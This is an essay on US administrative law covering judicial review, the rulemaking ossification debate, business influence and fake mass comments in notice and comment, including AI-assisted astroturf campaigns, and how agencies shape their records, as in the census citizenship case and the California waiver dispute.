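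Turner's 2022 model assumes that agencies learn the facts without effort, so it shows when an agency will act on its knowledge but not whether it will acquire any. For the model's result to apply, courts must also be able to ignore the policy entirely, which federal judges cannot quite do. *State Farm* requires them to ask whether the agency overlooked an important aspect of the problem, which is close to Turner's review of procedure. It also requires them to ask whether the decision was too implausible to be the product of expertise. The model gives some support to scholars such as Glicksman who want to separate the two questions, but it also shows that judging the policy can be worthwhile if agencies would work carefully anyway.

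### Has court review made rules rare?

In Stephenson's model, a heavy enough burden makes agencies both learn less and regulate less. Supporters of the ossification claim believe many agencies have reached that point. McGarity argued in 1992 that agencies cannot know which issues challengers will raise, so they prepare answers to every argument a court might find credible, "no matter how ridiculous they may appear to agency staff". That year Donald Elliott, who had coined the term "ossification", wrote that notice and comment served mainly to build a record for the courts, not to collect information. *Demystifying Deossification* (Seidenfeld 1997) discusses both claims and cites a government audit which found that by April 1988 EPA had met only 15 of the 66 deadlines in a hazardous-waste statute.

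The best-known history concerns NHTSA, the road safety agency that lost in *State Farm*. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, describes how the agency shifted from writing safety standards to recalls after failed attempts at rulemaking. It dates important changes in the agency's practice to the mid-1970s. A recall requires the agency to show that cars already on the road have a defect, whereas a new standard requires it to predict how a design will perform in cars not yet built. If Mashaw and Harfst are right, the courts' demands for better predictions led the agency to choose work that required less prediction.

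But in one agency's history, it is hard to separate the courts' influence from everything else that happened at the time. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) makes this objection to case studies of ossification in general, since internal controversy or uncertainty about policy can also delay a rule.

In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied rules from all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. They compared rules that had to go through additional steps, such as review by the White House budget office or an analysis of effects on small businesses, with rules that did not. The additional steps did not generally slow agencies down and may have sped rules up, although this effect faded or reversed as proposals got older. The study is weak evidence about the effect of judicial review,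 because courts could apply hard-look review to rules in both groups and had been doing so since before 1983.

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, came closer to comparing rulemaking with and without strict review. They collected the 2,792 proposed rules and 2,718 final rules that the Interior Department issued through notice and comment from 1950 to 1990, and treated 1976 as the start of the supposedly ossified period. They left the first five years out of the averages because the department had made little effort to use notice and comment before the mid-1950s. The department's average annual output of both proposed and final rules was more than 50% higher after 1975 than before.

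Rulemaking trends differed widely among the department's agencies. The Fish and Wildlife Service increased its rulemaking by more than 170%, probably in part because the Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave it many new rules to write. The Bureau of Indian Affairs issued 28% fewer proposals and 36% fewer final rules, and the Bureau of Mines almost stopped, issuing three proposals in the 1980s. The Yackees concluded that the evidence for serious or widespread ossification was mixed and fairly weak.

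This is good evidence that agencies did not abandon notice and comment after courts became stricter, but weaker evidence that strict courts did not deter particular rules. A count gives a routine rule as much weight as one that affects a whole industry, and ossification should mainly affect expensive and controversial rules. Interior also had more to regulate after the environmental laws of the 1970s, so its output could rise and still fall short of what it would have been with lenient courts. The Yackees measured delay from the proposal to the final rule, which leaves out any time an agency spent building a record before it published the proposal.

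Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, that the Yackees needed a standard for how long is too long. One standard he proposed was the opinion of people who know particular agencies well, and he wrote that ossification is a serious problem by that standard. Such people may know about rules that agencies considered and dropped, which counts of published proposals leave out. They may also remember the few rules that took a decade better than the hundreds that went through quickly.

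More recent work has not settled the dispute. Yackee and Yackee (2024), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies in all 50 states. Their answers suggested that these agencies issue many rules and issue them quickly, although the leaders were reporting on their own agencies. Some politicians appear to believe that procedure deters rules. *The Procedure Fetish*, a law review article, describes a series of Republican proposals in Congress that would add so many procedures that agencies would struggle to act or give up before starting. One would require cross-examination at a hearing for rules with large effects.

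### After a remand

Agencies' actions after losing in court give a better idea of whether they lacked knowledge or only an adequate explanation. An agency that had not done its research should often issue a different rule after a remand, while one that knew enough but explained itself badly should be able to issue much the same rule with better reasons.

In *Ossification Revisited*, Jordan (2000) traced the rules that the D.C. Circuit remanded from 1985 to 1995. According to the Yackees, there were 61 remands, and the agency recovered its original policy at least in part after 56 of them (about 92%). Agencies often did so fairly quickly by explaining the rule again. A Jotwell review of the Yackees' article gives the number of cases as 71.

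Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott's 1990 study of appeals court review of agencies found more change, with challengers eventually winning major changes in about 40% of the cases that courts sent back. But the study covered agency decisions of every kind, and challenges to rules made up only about 9% of its cases from 1984 and 1985. Many of the others were decisions about a single company or person, which an agency can reverse without giving up a policy. The two studies measured different outcomes too, and a rule that an agency partly recovered may also have undergone a major change.

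Jordan's results suggest that most remanded rules needed better explanations more than better research. They are also consistent with agencies learning something on remand that confirmed their original choice. EPA's cement standards survived on remand only after the agency responded to Striker's criticism of its tests, which may have required more engineering as well as more writing. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to check whether the record on remand contained evidence missing from the original.

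Remands can be harmful even when the recovery rate is high. A remanded rule has to compete with the agency's other priorities, and a new president may no longer want it. Courts can reduce the harm by leaving the rule in force while the agency repairs its reasons, a practice called remand without vacatur. Daugirdas, in the *New York University Law Review*, reports the view that the practice may encourage agencies to attempt comprehensive rules. But it also makes losing in court less harmful to the agency, and in Gailmard and Patty's model the prospect of a harmful loss makes an agency investigate.

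### Rules that nobody proposed

Jordan could study only rules that agencies had finished and defended in court, and the Yackees' federal data begin with proposals. Neither study would include a rule that an agency decided not to propose, or replaced with guidance, because it feared the courts. The agencies in Jordan's sample may also have had better evidence and more determined leaders than most, which would make recovery look easier than it is for a typical agency.

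Neither study measured how much agencies knew, and the number of rules they issued is a poor measure of it. In the illustrative table based on Stephenson's model, raising the burden from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the share of possible rules the agency issues from 87% to 13%, but its chance of learning the truth is the same at both levels. Raising the burden from 0.2 to 0.4 hardly changes the number of rules but makes the agency four times as likely to learn the truth. The Yackees' evidence that agencies kept up their output could therefore mean that review made them better informed or that it never imposed much of a burden.

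Agencies' success in court is no better as a measure. *Deference Realities* (2026) found no consistent link between how often agencies won and the courts' approach to deference, which changed several times, including with the adoption of *Chevron*. As with Gersen and Vermeule's count of Supreme Court cases, this may only mean that agencies adapt to what courts require. Challengers can also change which cases they bring.

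Some evidence of learning comes from environmental impact statements, the reports that agencies must prepare before actions that could seriously harm the environment. Courts have required agencies to consider all reasonable alternatives in these reports. According to Seidenfeld, this has led agencies to study in depth some alternatives that they might otherwise never have considered. In one case, an appeals court made the Forest Service consider changing its timber contracts before it adopted a five-year harvesting plan. But an agency that considers an alternative to satisfy a judge may not change its decision because of it.

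Researchers could test learning more directly by comparing agencies' forecasts with what happened later. For example, they could compare EPA's estimate of a rule's cost with what companies spent to comply. If strict review makes agencies learn more, their forecasts should become more accurate when courts become stricter. If records grow longer but forecasts stay as inaccurate as before, that would support the critics who think the additional work goes mostly into writing.

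## Whose information comes in through public comments?

Notice and comment lets agencies learn from outsiders. Commenters can supply facts the agency lacks, as when Nova Scotia told the FDA that the agency's heat requirement would destroy some kinds of smoked fish as a product. They can also raise objections that the agency would rather not raise against its own rule, as Striker did once he had the details of the kiln tests.

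Other people could check both of these claims. An inspector could heat some whitefish to 180°F and look at the result, and another engineer could redo Striker's calculation. A form letter opposing a rule makes no such checkable claim. At most it adds one to the number of opponents, and only if the person named on it exists and agreed to send it.

Marcum and Paine (2026), who both once had to read and answer comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. According to the Federalist Society's *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, the public tends to treat commenting as a vote, while regulators value comments only if they provide technical information.

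Public opinion can be a relevant fact. NHTSA feared in 1981 that drivers would resent paying for automatic belts, and drivers knew better than the agency whether they would. But most people who comment either care a lot about the issue or were reached by a campaign, so a survey of randomly chosen drivers would have been a better guide than the comments.

### Who takes part, and who gets changes

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analyzed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters had an important influence on the content of the final rules, and other commenters did not. Businesses' influence grew as their share of the comments rose. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, businesses wrote 57% of the comments and public interest groups wrote 6%.

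The sample is small and predates Regulations.gov, the website that has collected most agencies' comments since 2003. The result also doesn't explain why businesses got their way. They may have had better data, or agencies may have feared lawsuits. An agency can learn from a company that knows what a new filter costs to run, but the company may report high costs and keep quiet about low ones. Milgrom and Roberts's argument that competition brings out the facts requires someone on the other side to have evidence too.

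*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied the 90 rulemakings in which EPA set emission standards for toxic air pollutants. According to the Center for American Progress, industry provided 81% of the comments and public interest groups 4%. The gap in detailed comments matters more, because an agency has to answer those to satisfy a court. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* reports that regulated firms filed the vast majority of the detailed comments, while the people the rules protected, and the groups representing them, filed only a few general ones.

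Wagner and colleagues also looked at what happened before EPA published a proposal and after it issued the final rule, as a review on Jotwell explains. Regulated firms dominated the informal meetings with officials as well. A company that gives EPA's engineers its cost figures early can influence the first draft before opponents have a proposal to respond to. If that draft contains what the company wanted, the company has nothing to ask for in its comments, and a study that looked only at comments and the changes that followed would find that it had no influence.

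These figures also affect how a judge should read a thin record. If environmental groups rarely have the staff to study an air-toxics rule, their silence is weak evidence that the rule is strict enough.

Some newer research suggests that groups outside business have a better chance of influencing rules than earlier studies implied. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that agencies change rules in response to interest groups' comments, especially comments from coalitions of many different kinds of organization. An agency may reasonably trust a claim more when groups with different interests support it. But broad coalitions may also form around requests that agencies were likely to grant anyway.

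Other routes to influence favor business. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* finds that lobbying coalitions were more successful when they got more members of Congress involved, but that legislators sided disproportionately with private interests such as business-led coalitions. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee studied meetings with the White House office that reviews agencies' rules. More lobbying there led to more extensive changes, and the process tended to favor business, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that supports stronger regulation.

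### Too much information

A well-funded party can also gain by submitting more material than anyone can read. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, blames this problem on Congress and the courts, which never required participants to filter what they submit.

Companies have an incentive to write overlong comments because of legal rules that each make sense separately. A challenger may lose any argument it leaves out of its comments and risks almost nothing by writing too much, so its lawyers include everything. The agency must answer every significant comment, so its staff have to read it all to find out what is significant. If they miss a significant point, the challenger can use the omission to attack the regulation.

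Suppose a trade association's comment makes 200 technical points, and EPA's staff need two days to check and answer each one, or 400 days of work in all. An environmental group's only scientist works at the same speed and can spend 20 days on the rule, which is enough to check ten points. Nobody with an opposing interest will check the other 190. The agency may concede some of those because conceding is quicker than answering, and the record will be just as hard for a reviewing judge to read.

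The disclosure models mostly assume that reading takes no time or effort, so they leave out another way to hide evidence. A party can submit more material than anyone will read, with an unfavorable test result on page 1,400 of an appendix. It has then formally disclosed the result but can expect nobody to notice it.

Courts let agencies ignore trivial comments, which provides some filter. But the filter works only if agencies can predict which comments judges will consider significant, and McGarity complained that they can't. Limiting the length of comments would reduce the burden, but it could also keep out the full test reports that make a comment checkable.

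### Mass comments

Most rules attract few comments, but a handful attract enormous numbers. Marcum and Paine examined 62,432 rulemaking dockets, the online files for individual rules, with 19.77 million published comments. The average number of comments per year rose from about 46,000 in 2000–2007 to 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. The increase came from organized campaigns that more often produced very large responses on a small number of rules, not from a matching rise in the number of dockets.

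Agencies can treat identical letters as one, and EPA often posts a single letter to represent thousands of copies. Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that EPA received 121,798 comments on its recent rule about which waters federal law protects. It posted 2,095 of them, including 47 records that each represented a mass campaign. This fits the duty to respond, because an agency needs to answer the same argument only once, however many people submit it.

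Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the website added that number to the docket's comment count. Marcum and Haddad tested this on a federal land-management docket, and the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a White House proposal about federal grants as a measure of public interest, but the agency had posted only about 164,000. An order about the maintenance of one Airbus model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that somebody inflated that number, but they can't think of another explanation.

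The agency that runs the website removed the question on September 4, 2026, but did not correct the old totals. In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, adopted a recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments, one of four in its *Adoption of Recommendations*. In October 2026, the Conference asked the public how agencies should process comments.

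### The net neutrality docket

The largest known case of fake comments involved the FCC's 2017 repeal of its net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

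An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments opposing net neutrality, at about 50 cents each. The marketing companies it hired copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that those people had agreed to take part. One company used personal details that hackers had stolen and somebody had posted online. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favor of net neutrality. Investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million comments.

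The fake comments slightly favored keeping the rules, about 9.3 million to 8.5 million, but the FCC repealed the rules anyway, which suggests the count did not decide the matter. According to the industry group's internal documents, the campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, so its organizers may have wanted to make the decision easier to defend in public rather than to change anyone's mind.

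The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines and to change how they run such campaigns. That year the security expert Bruce Schneier warned on his blog (Schneier on Security, 2021) that investigators had caught the scheme because it was fairly crude, and that AI was making it possible to produce genuine-seeming comments in bulk.

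### The air-quality campaigns of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted seven to five against rules to encourage switching from gas to electric heaters. The district's staff had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The district usually receives fewer than ten comments on an item, but it had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules.

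Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, a company that advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. The *Los Angeles Times* uncovered CiviClick's role through public records requests, and Government Technology reprinted the story as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

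Despite that headline, nobody has established that AI wrote the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive denied using AI in this campaign, though the company offers AI tools for personalizing messages. It's unclear how many of the senders had agreed to take part. District staff contacted 172 of them, and five replied. Two said they had sent the message, and three said they knew nothing about it. If those replies were accurate, the number of false letters in the sample could be anywhere from three to 170. People whose names had been misused may have been more or less likely to reply than the others. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had drafted.

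Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and Klink said almost 40 local governments had opposed the rules. The board's members are local politicians and appointees who may see following public opinion as their job. A federal agency that has to defend its reasons in court would have more trouble justifying a decision by citing 20,000 emails.

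Similar campaigns have appeared elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a software company that uses AI sent the regional air regulator at least 85 letters opposing a rule on gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for them. The *San Francisco Chronicle* found ten people who denied sending the opposition comments that carried their names. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the regulator's staff noted the local opposition and recommended a year's delay. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but neither has explained what the money was for. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in several communities received floods of seemingly fake messages opposing renewable energy.

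In March 2026, 22 elected officials in California asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both air-quality campaigns, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the Los Angeles regulator is considering whether to require proof that each commenter is human.

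The state senate voted 38 to 0 for a bill under which an AI system would not count as a "person" entitled to comment. *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, proposed amendments that would protect people who use AI to write their own comments and make it illegal to pretend that a real person had taken part. The ban on pretending comes closer to addressing the problem, because the disputed letters carried the names of real people, and a rule about who counts as a person would not necessarily have stopped them.

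### When writing is free

Letters that show only how many people hold a view lose the most value as evidence when anyone can produce text without effort. Writing to an agency used to take some effort, so a letter showed that its author cared at least enough to make it. Stephenson made a similar argument about agencies and their records. Suppose that how strongly people feel is spread evenly from 0 to 10. If only people who feel more strongly than 6 find a letter worth the effort, the average among those who write is 8. If that threshold falls to 1, the average falls to 5.5, and officials can no longer tell the people who care deeply from those who barely care. If a company can also use people's names without asking, officials learn nothing from the letters about what those people think.

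Checking identities would restore an accurate count of commenters but not the information about how strongly they feel. It would also put off some genuine commenters. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club warned in Planning Magazine that more safeguards would discourage people from taking part. The effort people put into commenting was always an imperfect measure of how strongly they felt. Moving meetings online made commenting easier for people with shift work, disabilities or children, whose earlier silence did not mean they cared less.

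Personal accounts are also vulnerable to fabrication. A homeowner who writes that a new heater would require $8,000 of electrical work may be telling the agency something it doesn't know, and staff could check the claim if the letter included an address and an electrician's quote. Without those details, the letter is no more believable than the thousand similar ones that software could produce. AI can also reword each letter in a campaign, so staff can no longer set aside exact copies and may have to read far more to find the same argument.

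An argument that readers can check keeps its value whoever wrote it. NHTSA's repeal ignored airbags, and that objection would have been just as good if a machine had made it. The same is true of measurements, as long as the comment includes the method and somebody is able and willing to repeat the work. Automated writing tools may even help groups with few staff search a long record for mistakes that previously only industry's experts would have found.

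But Wagner's problem gets worse when objections are easy to write. In Britain, an online service called Objector scans a planning application, ranks possible grounds for objecting by likely impact and writes the letter. Its founders built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a single project. Some of its objections will be sound, but officials will have to read them all to find out which. An American agency that received thousands of such comments would have to do the same, because a court might later send the rule back over a point raised in any one of them.

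## How do agencies game the record?

Commenters can submit more material than an agency's staff can read, and agency officials can make a record less informative than it looks. They can give a reason other than the real one, present a value judgment as a scientific finding, leave awkward documents out of the record, choose a procedure that requires no record, or time a rule to give opponents less chance to fight it. They can also cite studies that do not exist, though this may happen by accident when they draft with AI.

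Agencies can game the record more easily because courts ordinarily trust the government. Under the *presumption of regularity*, judges assume that officials follow the rules and tell the truth. Kranz (2025) writes in *When Government Gets It Right* that judges normally trust an agency's account of how it reached a decision, which documents it relied on and why it acted. A challenger who thinks the account is false has to find evidence, usually without access to the agency's files. Gavoor and Platt, in *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity*, call the presumption imprecise and point out that the Supreme Court has never described its limits.

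### A reason for the census question

In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship, which no census had done since 1950. The dispute over the question led to the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the leading case on *pretext*, meaning a stated reason that is not the real one.

Ross wrote in a memo that the Justice Department had asked for the citizenship question. It wanted citizenship data for each census block to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bars states from drawing districts that dilute minority votes. The Census Bureau, part of Ross's own department, predicted that the question would discourage some noncitizens from responding and recommended taking the data from other agencies' records instead. Ross thought those records inadequate because they were missing for more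 than 10% of the population, so he decided to use them and also ask the question.

Eighteen states and many other parties sued, and the evidence came out in stages:

1. In June 2018 the government filed its administrative record, which included the Justice Department's letter of December 2017 and several Census Bureau memos. A judge with only these documents would have seen one department answering another's routine request.
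2. Soon afterward, at the Justice Department's urging, the government added a memo in which Ross gave more background. He had begun considering the question in early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it.
3. The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete. In July, Judge Jesse Furman ordered the government to complete it. He also allowed discovery, in which one side can demand documents and testimony from the other. According to Courthouse News, the government had to produce a privilege log, a list of the documents it was withholding, and the challengers could question ten witnesses.
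4. The two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages to the record, including internal emails.
5. Furman later ordered Ross to testify, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold. It let the challengers question the acting head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division.

The new documents did not fit Ross's account. He had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing suggested he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question but set out to "find the best rationale". The director approached the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration review office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act, without success. The Civil Rights Division showed interest only after Ross himself contacted the attorney general. Commerce staff and advisers then contributed heavily to the letter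 requesting the question.

When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined. A department that needed the data would have had good reason to listen. A judge can notice this without knowing statistics, by comparing what the department did with what its stated reason would lead it to do.

After an eight-day trial in *New York v. U.S. Dep't of Commerce*, Judge Furman ruled that the voting-rights reason was a pretext. He based this conclusion on the completed official record alone and found that the outside evidence merely confirmed it.

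The Supreme Court agreed with him about the pretext but not about the rest. Five Justices held that the decision was reasonable and reasonably explained, so it would have survived ordinary hard-look review. Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote that part, then joined the other four Justices in holding that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived". They sent the decision back to the department. The census forms were nearly due at the printer, and the government printed them without the question.

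This rule is easy to get around. The Court accepted that officials may arrive with policies already in mind, look for other agencies' support and have unstated political reasons alongside the stated ones. Ross lost because he gave only one reason and it seemed to have played no real part in his decision. An official who gave two reasons, one of them genuine, would probably have won, and one who made phone calls instead of sending emails might have won too. A memo that the government chose to file also gave the challengers a way to contest Ross's stated reason.

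Justice Thomas, dissenting on this point, wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted that an otherwise adequate reason was sincere. He feared that opponents would allege pretext in every important case and that courts would face endless discovery.

The lawsuit also did not establish why Ross wanted the question, which shows that pretext review can expose a false reason without revealing the true one. Furman found that Ross had acted for some reason unrelated to voting rights but could not find that the reason was discrimination, though he said Ross's testimony might have changed that.

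### Value choices presented as science

An official can also believe every word of an explanation that hides the most important choice. Wendy Wagner's *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) argued that agencies often hide such choices when they limit exposure to poisons. Some questions sound scientific but science cannot answer them in practice, so the agency has to decide which mistakes would be worse. Wagner argued that agencies then present the result as if the science had dictated it.

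Suppose that 10% of rats develop tumors at a dose of 100 units, and an agency must decide whether to allow a million people to be exposed to 1 unit. (The numbers are made up.) If the risk is proportional to the dose, it is 0.1% at 1 unit, or 1,000 cases. If it is proportional to the square of the dose, it is 0.001%, or ten cases. If the chemical is harmless below some threshold, and 1 unit is under it, the exposure causes no cancer. The agency can hardly test enough rats to detect a risk of one in 100,000, so it cannot tell from the experiment which assumption is right. An agency that worries more about cancer than about the cost of controls will choose the first assumption, and one that worries more about the cost will choose the second or third.

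Agencies can present a value judgment as a scientific finding, so that a judge sees an equation, a number and a statement that the limit rests on the best available science. Hard-look review gives agencies a reason to do this. In Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC, a 1983 case on nuclear power, the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An agency that admits to a value judgment may get less deference, and its leaders may get more of the blame from whoever loses.

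An opposing toxicologist could expose the choice by redoing the calculation with a different assumption and getting a different limit. This requires the agency's data and model, so the duty to disclose them matters as much here as in the cement case. The duty to answer comments then requires the agency to explain why it chose one assumption over the other. The Second Circuit made a similar demand of the FDA in the smoked fish case.

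These remedies depend on someone being able to afford a toxicologist. Wagner's argument also relies on agencies' incentives and examples, so it gives no estimate of how often agencies do this.

Ross was insincere about voting rights but open about his trade-off on accuracy. He wrote that the need for citizenship data outweighed the fear that fewer people would respond. The Justices who upheld that part of the decision treated that trade-off as his to make.

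### What goes into the file

The agency compiles the record on which the court will judge it. Agencies usually leave out drafts and internal emails so that staff can speak frankly while a decision is still open. This also gives them a respectable reason to leave out embarrassing documents, and the remaining file looks complete to a judge.

A court can order the agency to complete the record with material that belonged there from the start. It can also allow discovery beyond the record, but only if the challengers make the strong showing of bad faith that *Overton Park* requires. In the census case, the Supreme Court said that Furman should have ordered only completion at first. But it held that the 12,000 pages largely justified the discovery after the fact. Completion is less intrusive, and in this case it produced most of the useful evidence.

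A privilege log also helps with Dye's problem, in which outsiders cannot be sure the evidence exists. The judge cannot read the documents listed but knows they exist, and can ask why the agency is withholding a particular one.

Phillips and Moffa would let agencies use internal memos to defend a rule. If agencies could choose which memos to file, judges would see mostly the ones that support the rule. The proposal would work better if an agency that relied on some internal documents had to list the others on the same subject.

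An agency can also misuse evidence that is in the record. Furman found that Ross had ignored or "cherry-picked" some of the evidence, and that Commerce had revised the Census Bureau's description of its usual process for adding questions. Five Justices nonetheless considered Ross's use of the Bureau's evidence reasonable. Judges can disagree in good faith about whether an official weighed a study fairly, but leaving 12,000 pages out of the file is harder to defend.

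### Avoiding the procedure

Section 553 exempts some decisions from notice and comment, and an agency that uses an exemption may not have to produce much of a record. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that agencies issued about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposed rule. Many of these rules were urgent or routine, so the figure does not measure evasion.

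An agency can skip notice and comment by claiming *good cause*, meaning that the process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It often does this through an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterward. By then companies may have started to comply, and the agency has less reason to change its mind. Judges see a short statement of why the agency could not wait. A challenger can dispute that statement by showing, for example, that the agency had known of the supposed emergency for a year. Courts generally read the exception narrowly and can strike down a rule that relied on it without justification.

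In an April 2025 memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, President Trump told agencies to identify rules that were unlawful under ten recent Supreme Court decisions and to repeal them without notice and comment where the good-cause exception allowed. The justification was that public comment is unnecessary when the law forbids the rule.

This reasoning is sound if a rule is plainly illegal. But people often disagree about whether a rule is legal, and the comment period is where they would explain why and offer facts that may bear on the answer. In *Ohio v. EPA*, one of the ten decisions, the Court faulted the EPA for answering a comment inadequately. An agency that skips the comment period avoids that risk, but a court may reject its claim of good cause and restore the rule.

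An agency can also avoid taking comments by publishing its interpretation of a law as guidance. Companies may feel obliged to follow the guidance because they need the agency's approval. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit set aside EPA guidance on monitoring emissions because the agency was treating it as binding.

An agency may have to give reasons even when there is no comment period. In 2026 a federal judge struck down an Internal Revenue Service notice that limited how wind and large solar projects could qualify for two tax credits. According to Law360's *DC Judge Undoes IRS Wind, Solar Tax Credit Limitations*, the judge found that the government had not sufficiently explained the change or considered the people who had relied on the earlier policy.

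### California's waivers

An agency usually avoids notice and comment by denying that a document is a rule. In June 2026 EPA instead declared that four waivers it had granted California were rules. The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own vehicle emission standards, but EPA can grant California a waiver. It had granted these four between 2009 and 2024, for cars, trucks and lawn equipment, and had maintained for decades that such waivers were not rules.

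EPA relabeled California's waivers as rules and sent them to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. That law lets the Senate repeal a rule by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most legislation needs. Repeal would also make it hard for a later administration to restore California's powers. If EPA had tried to withdraw the waivers itself, it would have had to give reasons that California could challenge in court.

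On September 2, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, after finding that California was likely to win. Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, reports that she complained that EPA's "gamesmanship" might look clever but made a mockery of following the law honestly. She ordered EPA to do what it could to restore the situation that existed before June.

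According to *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress* (Mindock, 2026), Judge Howell saw two possibilities. Either relabeling the waivers was a new agency action, which a court can review, or EPA administrator Lee Zeldin had mislabeled them, in which case his reports to Congress may have been misleading.

The challengers in this case did not need internal emails, because EPA's published statements from earlier years contradicted its new position. But the law gave Howell less basis to act than Furman had. Guillén (2026), in *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump's air waiver rollback*, reports that at an August hearing she worried that agencies could decide "willy-nilly" what counts as a rule, but also questioned whether she could hear the case at all.

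The administration appealed. In November, senior Republican senators argued that the law expressly limits what courts may do in this area. *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote under its own rules. The waivers may survive this attempt even if the ruling is overturned on appeal.

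### Timing and complexity

An agency that follows every required step can still choose how and when to take each one. Rachel Augustine Potter's *Bending the Rules* (2019) examines how career officials use this freedom to protect their rules from the president, Congress and the courts. They can write a preamble so long and technical that few outsiders will work through it, or keep the comment period short so that opponents have little time to organize. Potter also found that agencies tended to hurry when the political climate favored a rule and to slow down when it did not, apparently hoping it would improve.

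A reviewer sees only a date or a page count, and either can have an innocent explanation. A difficult rule takes longer and needs a longer preamble. It may also attract more political opposition, which would explain some of the link between opposition and longer delays or preambles without any strategy. Potter's comparison of many rules can show that agencies as a group behave strategically, but it would not help a challenger prove that an agency delayed a particular rule on purpose.

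The law does little to deter these tactics. No doctrine penalizes an agency for writing that is hard to read. Section 706 lets courts compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed", but no comparable provision covers a rule that was suspiciously quick, as long as the agency met the minimum periods. Congress can use the Congressional Review Act against rules that an outgoing administration finishes in its last months, which is one reason agencies pay attention to when they finish rules.

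Judges may even reward length and complexity if they read them as signs of effort, as Stephenson suggests. If Potter is right, agencies add some of that complexity to discourage readers. The effort would still show that the agency values the rule. But opposing experts would find fewer mistakes in a rule they had trouble reading, and a judge might wrongly take their silence as a sign that the rule is sound.

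### When judges stop trusting agencies

Judges have lately been less willing to presume regularity. In one case, the government justified mass layoffs at the Department of Education as a way to improve efficiency, though officials had publicly said the aim was to close the department. The federal judge ordered the agency to complete the record and allowed limited discovery into the real reason for the layoffs, according to Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*.

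Just Security, an online law and policy journal, also tracks such cases in *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)*. Goodman, Watt and colleagues (2026) sort court decisions since January 2025 into three groups: those in which judges were concerned that the government had not complied with court orders, distrusted its information or representations, or found its action arbitrary and capricious. By March 2026, the second group contained 90 cases.

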